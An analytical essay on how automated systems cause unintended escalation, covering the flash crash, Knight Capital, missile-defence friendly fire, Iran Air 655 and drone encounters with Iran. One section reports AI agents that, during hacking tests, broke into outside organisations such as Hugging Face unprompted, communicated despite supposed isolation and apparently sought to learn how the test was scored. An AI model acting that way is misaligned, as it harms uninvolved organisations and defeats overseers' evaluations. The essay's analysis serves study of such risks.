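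The regulators' account of the crash begins with one enormous sale, which people had ordered and had told a program to carry out without regard to price. People who cite the crash as a warning about war tend to simplify this account. Brown, Gould and Hamilton, for example, write in their essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that the regulators found high-frequency algorithms to be the "primary drivers". The decline was also slower than the crash's name suggests. Thirteen minutes passed between the start of the sale and the pause, and the company could in principle have stopped its program at any time. The crash looks more like inadvertent escalation than a clash that machines started by themselves.

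### The pause and the later circuit breakers

The exchange's Stop Logic safeguard is meant to prevent a cascade in which each automatic sale lowers the price enough to set off the next. It halts trading if the waiting orders would push the E-mini's price outside a preset range of 6 index points either way, or roughly half a percent. During the halt, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trade goes through. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does every morning.

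CME Group, which runs the exchange, testified that futures and shares had fallen almost together until the pause. The futures then stopped falling while the shares kept going down. CME Group had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the evidence is persuasive because prices in both markets depended on the same companies and only one market had the safeguard. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but worried that five seconds might be too short after major news.

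Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to work out what is happening, so the pause probably helped mainly by letting buy orders accumulate before the next sale could go through.

A pause can also fail if it applies in only one place. The New York Stock Exchange halted normal trading in several falling shares, but brokers' systems sent the orders to other exchanges, some of which probably had fewer buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover, according to CME Group's account of the day.

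After the 1987 crash, American exchanges adopted a rule that let them halt the whole market, but it was too broad to protect individual shares. Within weeks of the flash crash, they proposed circuit breakers for individual companies. According to SEC testimony that May, every exchange would stop trading an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved more than 10 percent in five minutes. Sudden swings have since hit other fast markets, including American government bonds in October 2014 and sterling in October 2016.

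### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 through an error in its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the function that stopped this code once an order was complete, and did not retest the code. Then, in July 2012, a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once activated the old code, so on the eighth server customers' orders activated the old code, which could no longer stop when an order was complete.

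That server turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Senior employees then saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't linked to any control that could stop the orders, and Knight had no procedure for halting the system, so the system kept trading while technicians looked for the fault.

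Knight's failure was a malfunction that a second technician or a proper test might well have prevented. It would have happened whatever software the other firms were using. Prices moved by more than 10 percent in 37 stocks in which Knight did most of the trading, but Knight itself lost the most. The SEC (2013) also made it pay $12 million, in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

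Knight's 45 minutes are a useful check on estimates of how fast people can intervene. Altmann and Sauer allowed a few minutes for thinking, but Knight's staff took far longer, even though they were at their desks and could see the position growing. They were trying to find the cause before stopping the system. An officer clearly instructed to switch off first and investigate later would probably be much quicker, but switching off a patrol boat under fire is a harder decision than disconnecting a trading server.

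### How well the comparison with war holds

Scharre objected that war has no referee who can call a halt. The exchange, by contrast, could stop every E-mini trader at once, including those who wanted to continue.

A market's exchange also records all orders in a single sequence on one clock, so nobody can dispute which came first. Investigators of the flash crash had trading records for every E-mini account, timed to the second, yet economists still disagree about the cause. After a clash at the reef, there would be two sets of logs from two clocks, and each navy would have reasons to keep its logs secret.

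Some of the damage in a market is reversible. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades made at prices more than 60 percent away from the market price, and most prices recovered the same afternoon. A navy can't reverse the sinking of a boat, but its government can offer to pay for the loss, and that offer is easier to accept if nobody was aboard.

Trading firms are rivals, and Kirilenko and colleagues found signs that the fastest traders were exploiting slower traders' out-of-date offers. But firms need the market to keep operating, and a crash attracts bargain hunters, whose buying helps prices recover. A fleet that has just lost half its boats gets no such help, and an enemy that believes the first salvo decides the battle has a reason to keep attacking.

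In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. A program can trade millions of times without running out of anything, whereas a patrol boat has limited ammunition. Arbitrage ties the prices of hundreds of shares together, but two boats at one reef may have no connection to those at the next. The flash crash therefore provides little evidence of how far a military exchange would spread, but it is good evidence that independently built systems can together produce a result none of their owners wanted, even while each works normally.

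### A circuit breaker between rivals

Brown, Gould and Hamilton still want a circuit breaker for military AI systems. They suggest that governments agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too quickly, a treaty would require all military AI systems to pause or scale back their attacks, while surveillance kept running so that commanders could see what was happening. They concede that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the circuit breaker.

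It is also unclear who would take the measurements that trip a circuit breaker. Each side would rely on its own sensors, and if only one side's breaker tripped, only that side would stop shooting.

A navy can avoid this problem by limiting its own craft, which requires no common measure. Knight had no such limit, but a navy could easily write one. It might allow boat B to fire one burst, then require it to withdraw and wait for an officer. If both boats had this limit, the exchange at the reef would end after two bursts. If only boat B had it, boat A could keep firing as boat B tried to leave. A government might accept that risk for a cheap patrol boat but not for one guarding an aircraft carrier.

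Rivals could also agree on a trigger both can observe, such as gunfire, after which all craft in the area would turn away for ten minutes. The Accenture trades suggest that such a pause would have to cover everything nearby. If the boats stopped while drones overhead carried on, the fight might move to the drones.

### Automated exchanges in cyberspace

Navies can at least keep their boats apart, but distance offers almost no protection to a computer network.

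Most automated cyber defence is harmless to outsiders, because it only blocks a connection or isolates an infected machine on the defender's own network. It becomes dangerous when the software is allowed to act on other people's networks. In *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times from September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes a scenario in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened.

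The retaliation might also hit the wrong target. Attackers often work through computers they have taken over, so an automatic counter-attack could disable a hospital's server in a third country. That country would then have a grievance against a government that never meant to attack it.

Even a government that correctly traces an attack to a rival's system may not know whether the rival ordered it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution points out that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. If the target were a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the rival had intended the attack.

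Jiang wants a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. It would be the closest equivalent to a trading pause, but it may be far too slow. Chinese officials did not answer American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks nobody in the Chinese system will talk until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. In that case, a hotline would do little to stop the automated exchange, though it could still help keep the governments from widening it afterwards.

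No publicly known case involves two states' automated cyber systems escalating against each other. States have good reasons to hide such a case, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

### AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

Companies have been more open about their own accidents. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking skills, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

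METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour on 26 August. It found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that many of them had joined the attack. The main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

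On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour when it tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without its cyber safeguards, in a full simulation. In some runs the model attacked targets outside its assignment, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

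These incidents show that autonomous software can attack an outside organisation without an order from its owner. They also support Scharre's worry about many copies of one system going wrong together. They are much weaker evidence about whether rival systems would escalate a clash. The agents in the July attack all belonged to one company, which was testing their ability to hack, and armed forces may supervise their own cyber tools more closely. Hugging Face had no military forces and had good reason to investigate rather than retaliate.

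The July dates are perhaps the most troubling detail for governments. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. If Hugging Face had been a military network with permission to strike back automatically, it could have done so more than a week before the other side could say that the attack was a mistake.

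## Accidents with automated weapons already in service

Air and missile defences are the oldest weapons that can find, classify and fire at a target with little human help. Armed forces automated them decades ago because crews have little time to react to an incoming missile. Some have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft, and the official inquiries are detailed enough to separate the machine's errors from the crew's.

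### A Tornado over Kuwait

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq War, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, instantly killing the pilot and navigator. A Patriot battery has a radar, a computer that classifies what the radar detects, and missile launchers. The crew of the battery that fired were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles that night. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at them.

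The error began with the computer's classification rules. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), these rules were very broad because they were meant to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The computer was working properly when it applied the rules to the Tornado, which they were never meant to cover.

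A reply from the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment would have prevented the mistake. IFF sends an aircraft a radio challenge, and a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted challenge, most likely because its IFF had lost power without setting off a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery.

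The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry's term for this, "autonomous" operation, means only that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, and it was people who decided to launch.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on identifying false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within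 the rules.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the missile on the screen did not exist, and interference between Patriot radars may have created it. An officer who did not realise that the system was in automatic mode told the crew to ready the launchers, and the system fired.

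Ricks (2004) wrote in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military took more than 20 months to release its report and disciplined nobody. White's father, a former combat pilot, said of the crew, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible."

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns. It found that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This arrangement would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and the Patriots faced only nine ballistic missiles. They engaged all nine, almost certainly with success.

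With so few real missiles, a large share of alarms will be false even if the classifier is very accurate. Suppose that a system never misses a real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 (an invented figure) for a missile. It would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that had learned to trust the system because it was right 99.99 percent of the time would overestimate how likely an alarm was to be correct.

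The board also found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone" on the battlefield. It recommended more human oversight and control.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The inquiry into the deadliest of these accidents reached almost the opposite conclusion. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. It had opened fire after two of the boats turned towards the American ships, which the Americans interpreted as hostile intent, much as boat B's software did at the reef. During the fight an Iranian Airbus took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian military. Its route led towards the cruiser, which shot it down seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people aboard.

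The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, recorded the whole flight. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared those recordings with what the crew said and did.

| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's computer (feet) | In the control room |
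|---|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The crew tell their superiors they will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Soon afterwards, an operator reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The missiles launch |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | The missiles hit |

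The airliner climbed throughout and sent a civilian IFF code. The report of an F-14 probably came from a badly aimed IFF receiver. An operator had pointed it at the aircraft during take-off and left it there for almost 90 seconds, so it stayed aimed at the airport as the airliner flew away and may have picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator should have moved the receiver, but the designers could also have made it follow the target automatically.

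The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The petty officer who made them had a display that must have shown the aircraft climbing. He may have mistaken its distance, which was falling, for its altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already believes. The officer advising the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he relied on his colleagues. "I had no reason to doubt them", he told the inquiry. Several men later remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet. The inquiry concluded that at least one of them was remembering its altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

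Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but held off because his ship had detected no radar signals from it. A delay would probably have exposed the error in the Tornado case, but here, as the aircraft came ten miles closer, Rogers received false reports that it was descending. The captain of the *Sides*, another American warship about 18 miles away, judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because it was not flying towards him.

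The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. General George Crist of Central Command thought the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one correct reading would have changed the outcome, because an attacker could also climb or send a civilian code.

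Crowe also pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Aegis supplied accurate clues, and the crew drew the wrong conclusion from them. The inquiry does not support the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected its answer.

The American military investigated itself and put much of the blame on Iran. Crowe conceded in 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been inside Iranian waters, although its crew had told the airliner that the ship was in international waters. The investigation's second-by-second data on altitude and IFF are more trustworthy than its conclusions about blame, partly because the data make the crew look worse.

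### Ship guns, a Super Hornet and a border drone

The Phalanx ship-defence gun has also had accidents. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate, set to automatic, fired at the cloud, and a few rounds hit the *Missouri*. In 1996 a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target for it. The crew ejected and survived. In both cases the gun worked roughly as designed but hit a friendly craft.

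In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 Super Hornet that was returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that the carrier's aircraft had first attacked a few hours earlier. The two aviators ejected before the cruiser's missile struck. The cruiser also fired at a second Super Hornet, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that this missile deactivated before impact.

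The same weakness as in 2003 reappeared 21 years later. The cruiser's IFF was faulty, and the operators, who had just come on shift, didn't know it. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the shared network that showed the positions of friendly aircraft had also dropped out many times, and reports of these failures did not move up the chain of command. Other information on the screens should have shown that the jets were friendly. In a statement quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), the Navy blamed too little training with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people willing to challenge a bad decision. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

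Weapons against small drones have caused similar confusion in peacetime. In February 2026, the use of an anti-drone laser near the Mexican border led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to close the airspace over El Paso, Texas. Later that month, according to members of Congress, the military used a laser to shoot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. The FAA and the Defense Department have since made an agreement on such weapons. Both incidents seem to have resulted from poor coordination between agencies rather than from automation.

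### Who trusts the machine too much

Automation bias, or too much trust in a computer, can lead people to act on a wrong instruction, as the Patriot crew did when they fired at the Tornado, or fail to act because no alarm has sounded. The opposite is algorithm aversion, when people ignore a machine's advice even though they have evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify an aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Giving up a correct answer on an algorithm's bad advice shows automation bias, and keeping a wrong answer against its good advice shows aversion.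 The experiment also varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

In one study, people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the answers. A short course on AI could therefore lead an operator to rely on the system too much, if it increased her trust without teaching her when to question it.

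In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 they invited, 236 completed it. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, the cadets were less prone to bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm. The researchers think military education may explain this, but admit they cannot prove it. The public had taken the test by mid-2023, so the cadets may also have benefited from two more years of everyday experience with AI.

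The result is encouraging, but the typical cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes and nobody was in danger. The men on the *Vincennes* made their decisions on a ship heeling sharply in a turn at 30 knots, with guns firing and loose equipment falling around them. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for weapons, crews will be worse at catching a more reliable weapon's errors, although there will be fewer of them.

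### When automation prevents a mistake

The Patriot cases suggest giving people more control, but on the *Vincennes* the crew reported the wrong altitude even though the computer had the right one. Software that compared the spoken reports with the radar track and flagged the contradiction might have saved 290 lives. Crowe recommended a more modest change, a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

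People also make such mistakes without automation. The *Vincennes* inquiry called visual identification the only positive way to tell friendly or commercial aircraft from hostile ones. Six years later, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. The GAO (1997), which reviewed the investigations for Congress, reported 26 deaths. That is more than eight times as many as in both Patriot shootdowns combined.

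Holding fire can also be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx, but the crew had left it on standby. Afterwards the Navy gave commanders clearer authority to fire before an attacker did. Fogarty listed the attack on the *Stark* among the reasons Rogers fired 14 months later.

Whether automation helps therefore depends partly on whether the software or the human operator is likely to have better information. Software is good at reading altitudes in situations that put people under stress, but a person with a radio and a wide view of the airspace may be better at questioning why a lone missile would be flying towards a friendly airfield. The Tornado's crew died because the Patriot operators had neither the radio link nor the wide view, and the software did not check whether a missile was likely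 to be on that course.

### How often it happens

These accidents show that automated weapons can attack targets their commanders never meant to attack. They aren't enough to calculate an accident rate, which would also require a count of the times the weapons worked safely. Navies don't publish how many hours their guns spend in automatic mode or how many friendly aircraft pass within range.

The Patriots in 2003 come closest to an exception, but even their error rate depends on whether one counts the times the system could have fired or the times it did. They shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot batteries had tracked every flight once, there would have been almost 2.5 million chances to make the mistake, and the rate would be about one in 1.2 million. But the board's summary describes Patriots firing at 11 targets,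 two of which were friendly aircraft, for an error rate of 18 percent.

For rival patrol boats, it would be most useful to measure accidents per close encounter, since that is when a misjudgement can lead to shooting. Their rate could easily be higher than the Patriot's, because rival craft may deliberately test each other, while friendly aircraft near a Patriot were mostly following published routes. However, navies might set their software more cautiously in peacetime.

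### Accidents among friends

Most of these accidents hit an ally or the same country's own forces. None set off a chain of automated replies, but this offers limited reassurance because almost none of the targets had an automated weapon that could have replied. The Defense Science Board describes a third incident in 2003 that was a little closer to an exchange, in which the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they believed to be an enemy missile system. A person made that decision too, and both sides belonged to the same coalition and had strong reason to stop.

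The airliner is the exception because it belonged to a rival. Iran accused the United States of shooting it down on purpose, while Washington apologised and said it would offer the families compensation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Iran did not openly retaliate with force. This is some evidence that even a terrible mistake need not lead to escalation, but Iran was exhausted after almost eight years of war with Iraq and was about to begin a ceasefire.

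Rivalry also made it harder to establish the facts. After the Tornado was lost, British and American investigators shared their evidence openly, and the British had the aircraft's data recorder and wreckage. Fogarty's team, investigating the loss of the Airbus, had to ask Iran for such evidence through diplomats and did not receive it.

The most important difference may be that these crews misidentified their targets. Better IFF could prevent many such errors, but it would do little at the reef, where boat B's software could correctly identify boat A as a rival navy's vessel and still misinterpret its turn towards boat B. Fogarty's inquiry proposed telling Iran that no navy was "capable of assessing the intentions of an aircraft in flight". It addressed this with a rule about behaviour both sides could observe, asking airliners to cross the Gulf above 25,000 feet if they wanted American ships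 to presume them harmless.

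## Encounters with uncrewed craft: what states did next

In most of those accidents, the people who fired had misidentified their target. But when armed forces have seized or destroyed a rival's uncrewed craft, they have usually known what it was and who owned it. These encounters are therefore poor evidence about misidentification, but much better evidence of how a government responds to losing a machine to a rival, which is the step between a clash and a war.

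| Encounter | Who acted, and was it intended? | Who controlled the craft? | Time to decide | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South China Sea, December 2016 | A Chinese navy crew deliberately took an American underwater glider | It followed a preset route | Days | China returned it after four days |
| Strait of Hormuz, June 2019 | Iran deliberately shot down an American RQ-4 | Remote operators | Almost a day | The United States planned a strike, then cancelled it |
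| Gulf and Red Sea, August to September 2022 | Iranian crews deliberately took three American sea drones | Mostly the drones' own software | Hours | The Americans had all three back within about a day |
| Black Sea, March 2023 | Russian pilots deliberately harassed an American MQ-9; the collision may have been an accident | Remote operators | Half an hour of harassment, then days | The United States protested |
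| Poland, September 2025 | About 20 Russian drones crossed the border; the intent is disputed | Probably preset routes | Minutes for each drone, days for the wider response | NATO aircraft shot some down, and NATO reinforced its eastern side |
| Arabian Sea, February 2026 | An American pilot deliberately shot down an Iranian drone | Probably remote operators | Long enough for several warnings | Plans for talks that week stood |
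| Southern Iran, May 2026 | Iran deliberately shot down an American MQ-1 | Remote operators | At most a day or so | The United States bombed Iranian sites, and Iran struck back |
| Near Larak Island, September 2026 | Two Iranian boats tried to take a sea drone, by the American account | The drone can operate by itself | Unclear | The United States destroyed both boats |

### Taking a machine and giving it back

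In December 2016 the American survey ship *Bowditch* was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines when a small boat from a Chinese navy rescue vessel took one of them. Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* gives the Pentagon's account. The Americans radioed to ask for the glider back, but the Chinese crew ignored the request and left, saying only that they were "returning to normal operations".

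The glider had been measuring things like salinity and temperature. DoD News' *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016) said it had just finished a "pre-programmed" route and called the seizure unlawful. Four days later a Chinese warship handed it to an American destroyer near the same spot. Lincoln Daily News' *China returns underwater drone, U.S. condemns 'unlawful' seizure* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman as saying the case showed that the two militaries had "quite smooth communication channels".

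Iran tried something similar in 2022 with Saildrones, small unarmed craft that the US Navy uses to watch shipping. On the night of 29 August, the Americans found an Iranian support ship towing one away in the Gulf. A patrol ship and a helicopter went after it and prevented the capture, according to *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf* (2022) by NAVCENT, the American naval command in the region. On 1 September, the Iranian frigate *Jamaran* lifted two more out of the Red Sea. Naval Today's *Iranian Navy frigate hijacks, then releases two US Navy sea drones* reports that the American fleet noticed at about 2 p.m. and got them back the next day.

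Iranian state television said the frigate had taken the drones "to prevent any possible accident" (Marine Link, *Iran Navy Seizes, Then Releases U.S. Unmanned Surface Vessels in Red Sea*, 2022). But NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022) puts the drones at least four nautical miles from the nearest shipping lane. Binnie's *Second incident highlights Iranian threat to US unmanned fleet* counts at least three seizures in less than a week. The seizures look more like a test of American reactions than a safety measure.

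Nobody in these cases had to decide within seconds. The crews could see each other, and the machines did nothing when sailors picked them up. The navy that seized a drone could also return it, whereas it couldn't have undone sinking a ship.

### The cancelled strike of 2019

Iran's shootdown of an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, came much closer to starting a fight. An Iranian missile hit the drone over or near the Strait of Hormuz at about 4 a.m. on 20 June 2019. The United States said it was in international airspace, 34 kilometres from the nearest Iranian land, while Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. The United States Institute of Peace includes both accounts in a collection of statements.

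Iran had plenty of time to decide how to respond. By its foreign minister's account, the drone took off at 00:14 and the missile crew targeted it at 04:05, almost four hours later. Iran also claimed to have sent several warnings, but an American spokesman said in Military.com's *CENTCOM* (2019) that no American aircraft had received one.

An Iranian general presented the choice of target as restraint. He said a crewed American P-8 patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard had been nearby, and that Iran had spared it because it only wanted to send a warning. The US military disputed the number of people but confirmed that a P-8 had been close to the drone. Roque, writing for the defence publisher Janes, thought the confirmation seemed to support the Iranian claim.

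At 7 p.m. on 20 June, almost 24 hours after the missile hit, officials in Washington were still expecting a retaliatory strike, according to KETR's *Trump Says He Called Off Strike On Iran*. President Trump said he then asked how many Iranians would die, was told about 150, and called off the strike ten minutes before it was due to begin because he did not think so many deaths were "proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". Accounts differ on whether the planes had already taken off.

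Trump had also suggested that "someone loose and stupid" had fired without authority, and Vice President Pence doubted that Iran's top leaders had approved the attack. This theory fits badly with the public statement of the Revolutionary Guards' commander, who had proudly claimed responsibility, but it gave Washington a reason not to retaliate. It resembles the malfunction excuse Leys described, except that here the victim offered it on the attacker's behalf.

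The United States did respond in other ways. Harper's Magazine's *Weekly Review* mentions a cyber operation and new sanctions.

In July 2019, Trump announced that an American warship had destroyed an Iranian drone, and Iran denied it (Vahdat and Rising, 2019, *Trump Says U.S. Destroyed Iranian Drone. Iran Says It Didn't Happen*). If no crew is missing, a government that would rather not respond can claim that nothing happened.

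### A collision and a border crossing

On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea for about half an hour, according to the United States. They dumped fuel on it and flew across its path until one of them hit its propeller, and the operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, said the interception was intentional but he did not know whether the collision was.

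The two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, and the Pentagon released the drone's video the day after that. In *Uncrewed but Confident*, published by War on the Rocks, Thomas Shugart argues that the Russian manoeuvres would have broken an existing agreement if the drone had been crewed. But he doubts that better rules would have prevented the collision, because Russia was willing to break them.

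Intent is harder to judge in the Polish case. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland during a large attack on Ukraine. Many appear to have been cheap decoys without warheads. Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate. Russia said it had planned no strikes on Poland, and Belarus said jamming had thrown the drones off course. Jamming could easily explain one stray drone but is less convincing for 20. If Belarus was right, though, the drones' software kept operating in a situation its designers had not planned for.

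Polish and allied fighters shot down a few of the drones. Poland then asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which members can use when they feel threatened. NATO also sent more aircraft to its eastern side. Nobody died, and according to Polish press reports, the worst damage to a house came from a missile that a Polish F-16 fired at one of the drones.

### The Gulf in 2026

On 3 February 2026 an American F-35C shot down an Iranian Shahed-139 drone that kept flying towards the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* despite several warnings. The carrier was about 500 miles from Iran's southern coast. Geo News' *US shoots down Iranian drone near USS Abraham Lincoln aircraft carrier* (2026) reported a day later that the two governments still expected to hold talks that Friday. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, but there is no obvious link between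 the war and the shootdown.

Governments sometimes retaliate when they lose an uncrewed aircraft, and the best evidence is from late May, during a ceasefire. Iran shot down an American MQ-1 drone, and American aircraft bombed radar and drone control sites at Goruk and on Qeshm Island. Iran said it had hit back, and Kuwait reported incoming drones and missiles. According to Overt Defense's *Iran Shoots Down US Navy RQ-4N Global Hawk* (2019), an American general named the Goruk area as the launch site of the missile that hit the RQ-4 that year. After that similar shootdown in the same area, the United States cancelled its planned strike.

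It is unclear how much the drone shootdown influenced the US decision to strike. Associated Press' *US bombs Iranian military sites* (2026) reports that US Central Command said it was responding to Iranian actions that "included" the shootdown. The two sides had also traded strikes the week before, according to Khaleej Times' *US says it struck Iranian drone command sites at the weekend* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *US hits Iran after drone shootdown over international waters* reports that the Revolutionary Guards put the shootdown early on Sunday, while Central Command dated its strikes to Saturday and Sunday, so either the two sides were using different time zones or some of the strikes came before the shootdown.

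A few days later, American forces shot down four Iranian drones heading for the Strait of Hormuz and then struck radar sites. The New Indian Express' *US shoots down Iranian drones near Hormuz, launches retaliatory radar strikes* (2026) reports that Trump played down the danger to the ceasefire. Later in June the two governments signed a memorandum to stop fighting. The United States resumed large-scale strikes in early July, accusing Iran of breaking the terms on the strait, according to a Russian news report, Профиль's *Иран заявил об уничтожении американского дрона*. So the exchange over the MQ-1 ended neither the talks nor, as far as anyone can tell, the ceasefire.

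By September Iran was targeting American sea drones again. Euronews' *Iranian forces target US naval drone trying to enter Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported one attempt on 6 September. Two days later Iran's navy claimed to have seized an underwater drone built to carry out long missions "independently", according to Oman Observer's *US hits 5 Iranian oil tankers, citing attempted strikes on warship*. The US military said the drone had malfunctioned and was no longer in US possession. *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the US also disputed an Iranian video that supposedly showed a Saildrone in flames.

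Then, on 14 September, two small boats approached a Saildrone near Larak Island. An American aerial drone fired two missiles and destroyed both boats, killing most of the people aboard, according to a US official cited in The Tribune's *US destroys two Iranian boats after bid to seize drone near Hormuz*. The official said the men belonged to the Revolutionary Guards and were trying to steal the Saildrone. Iranian officials said the men were fishermen.

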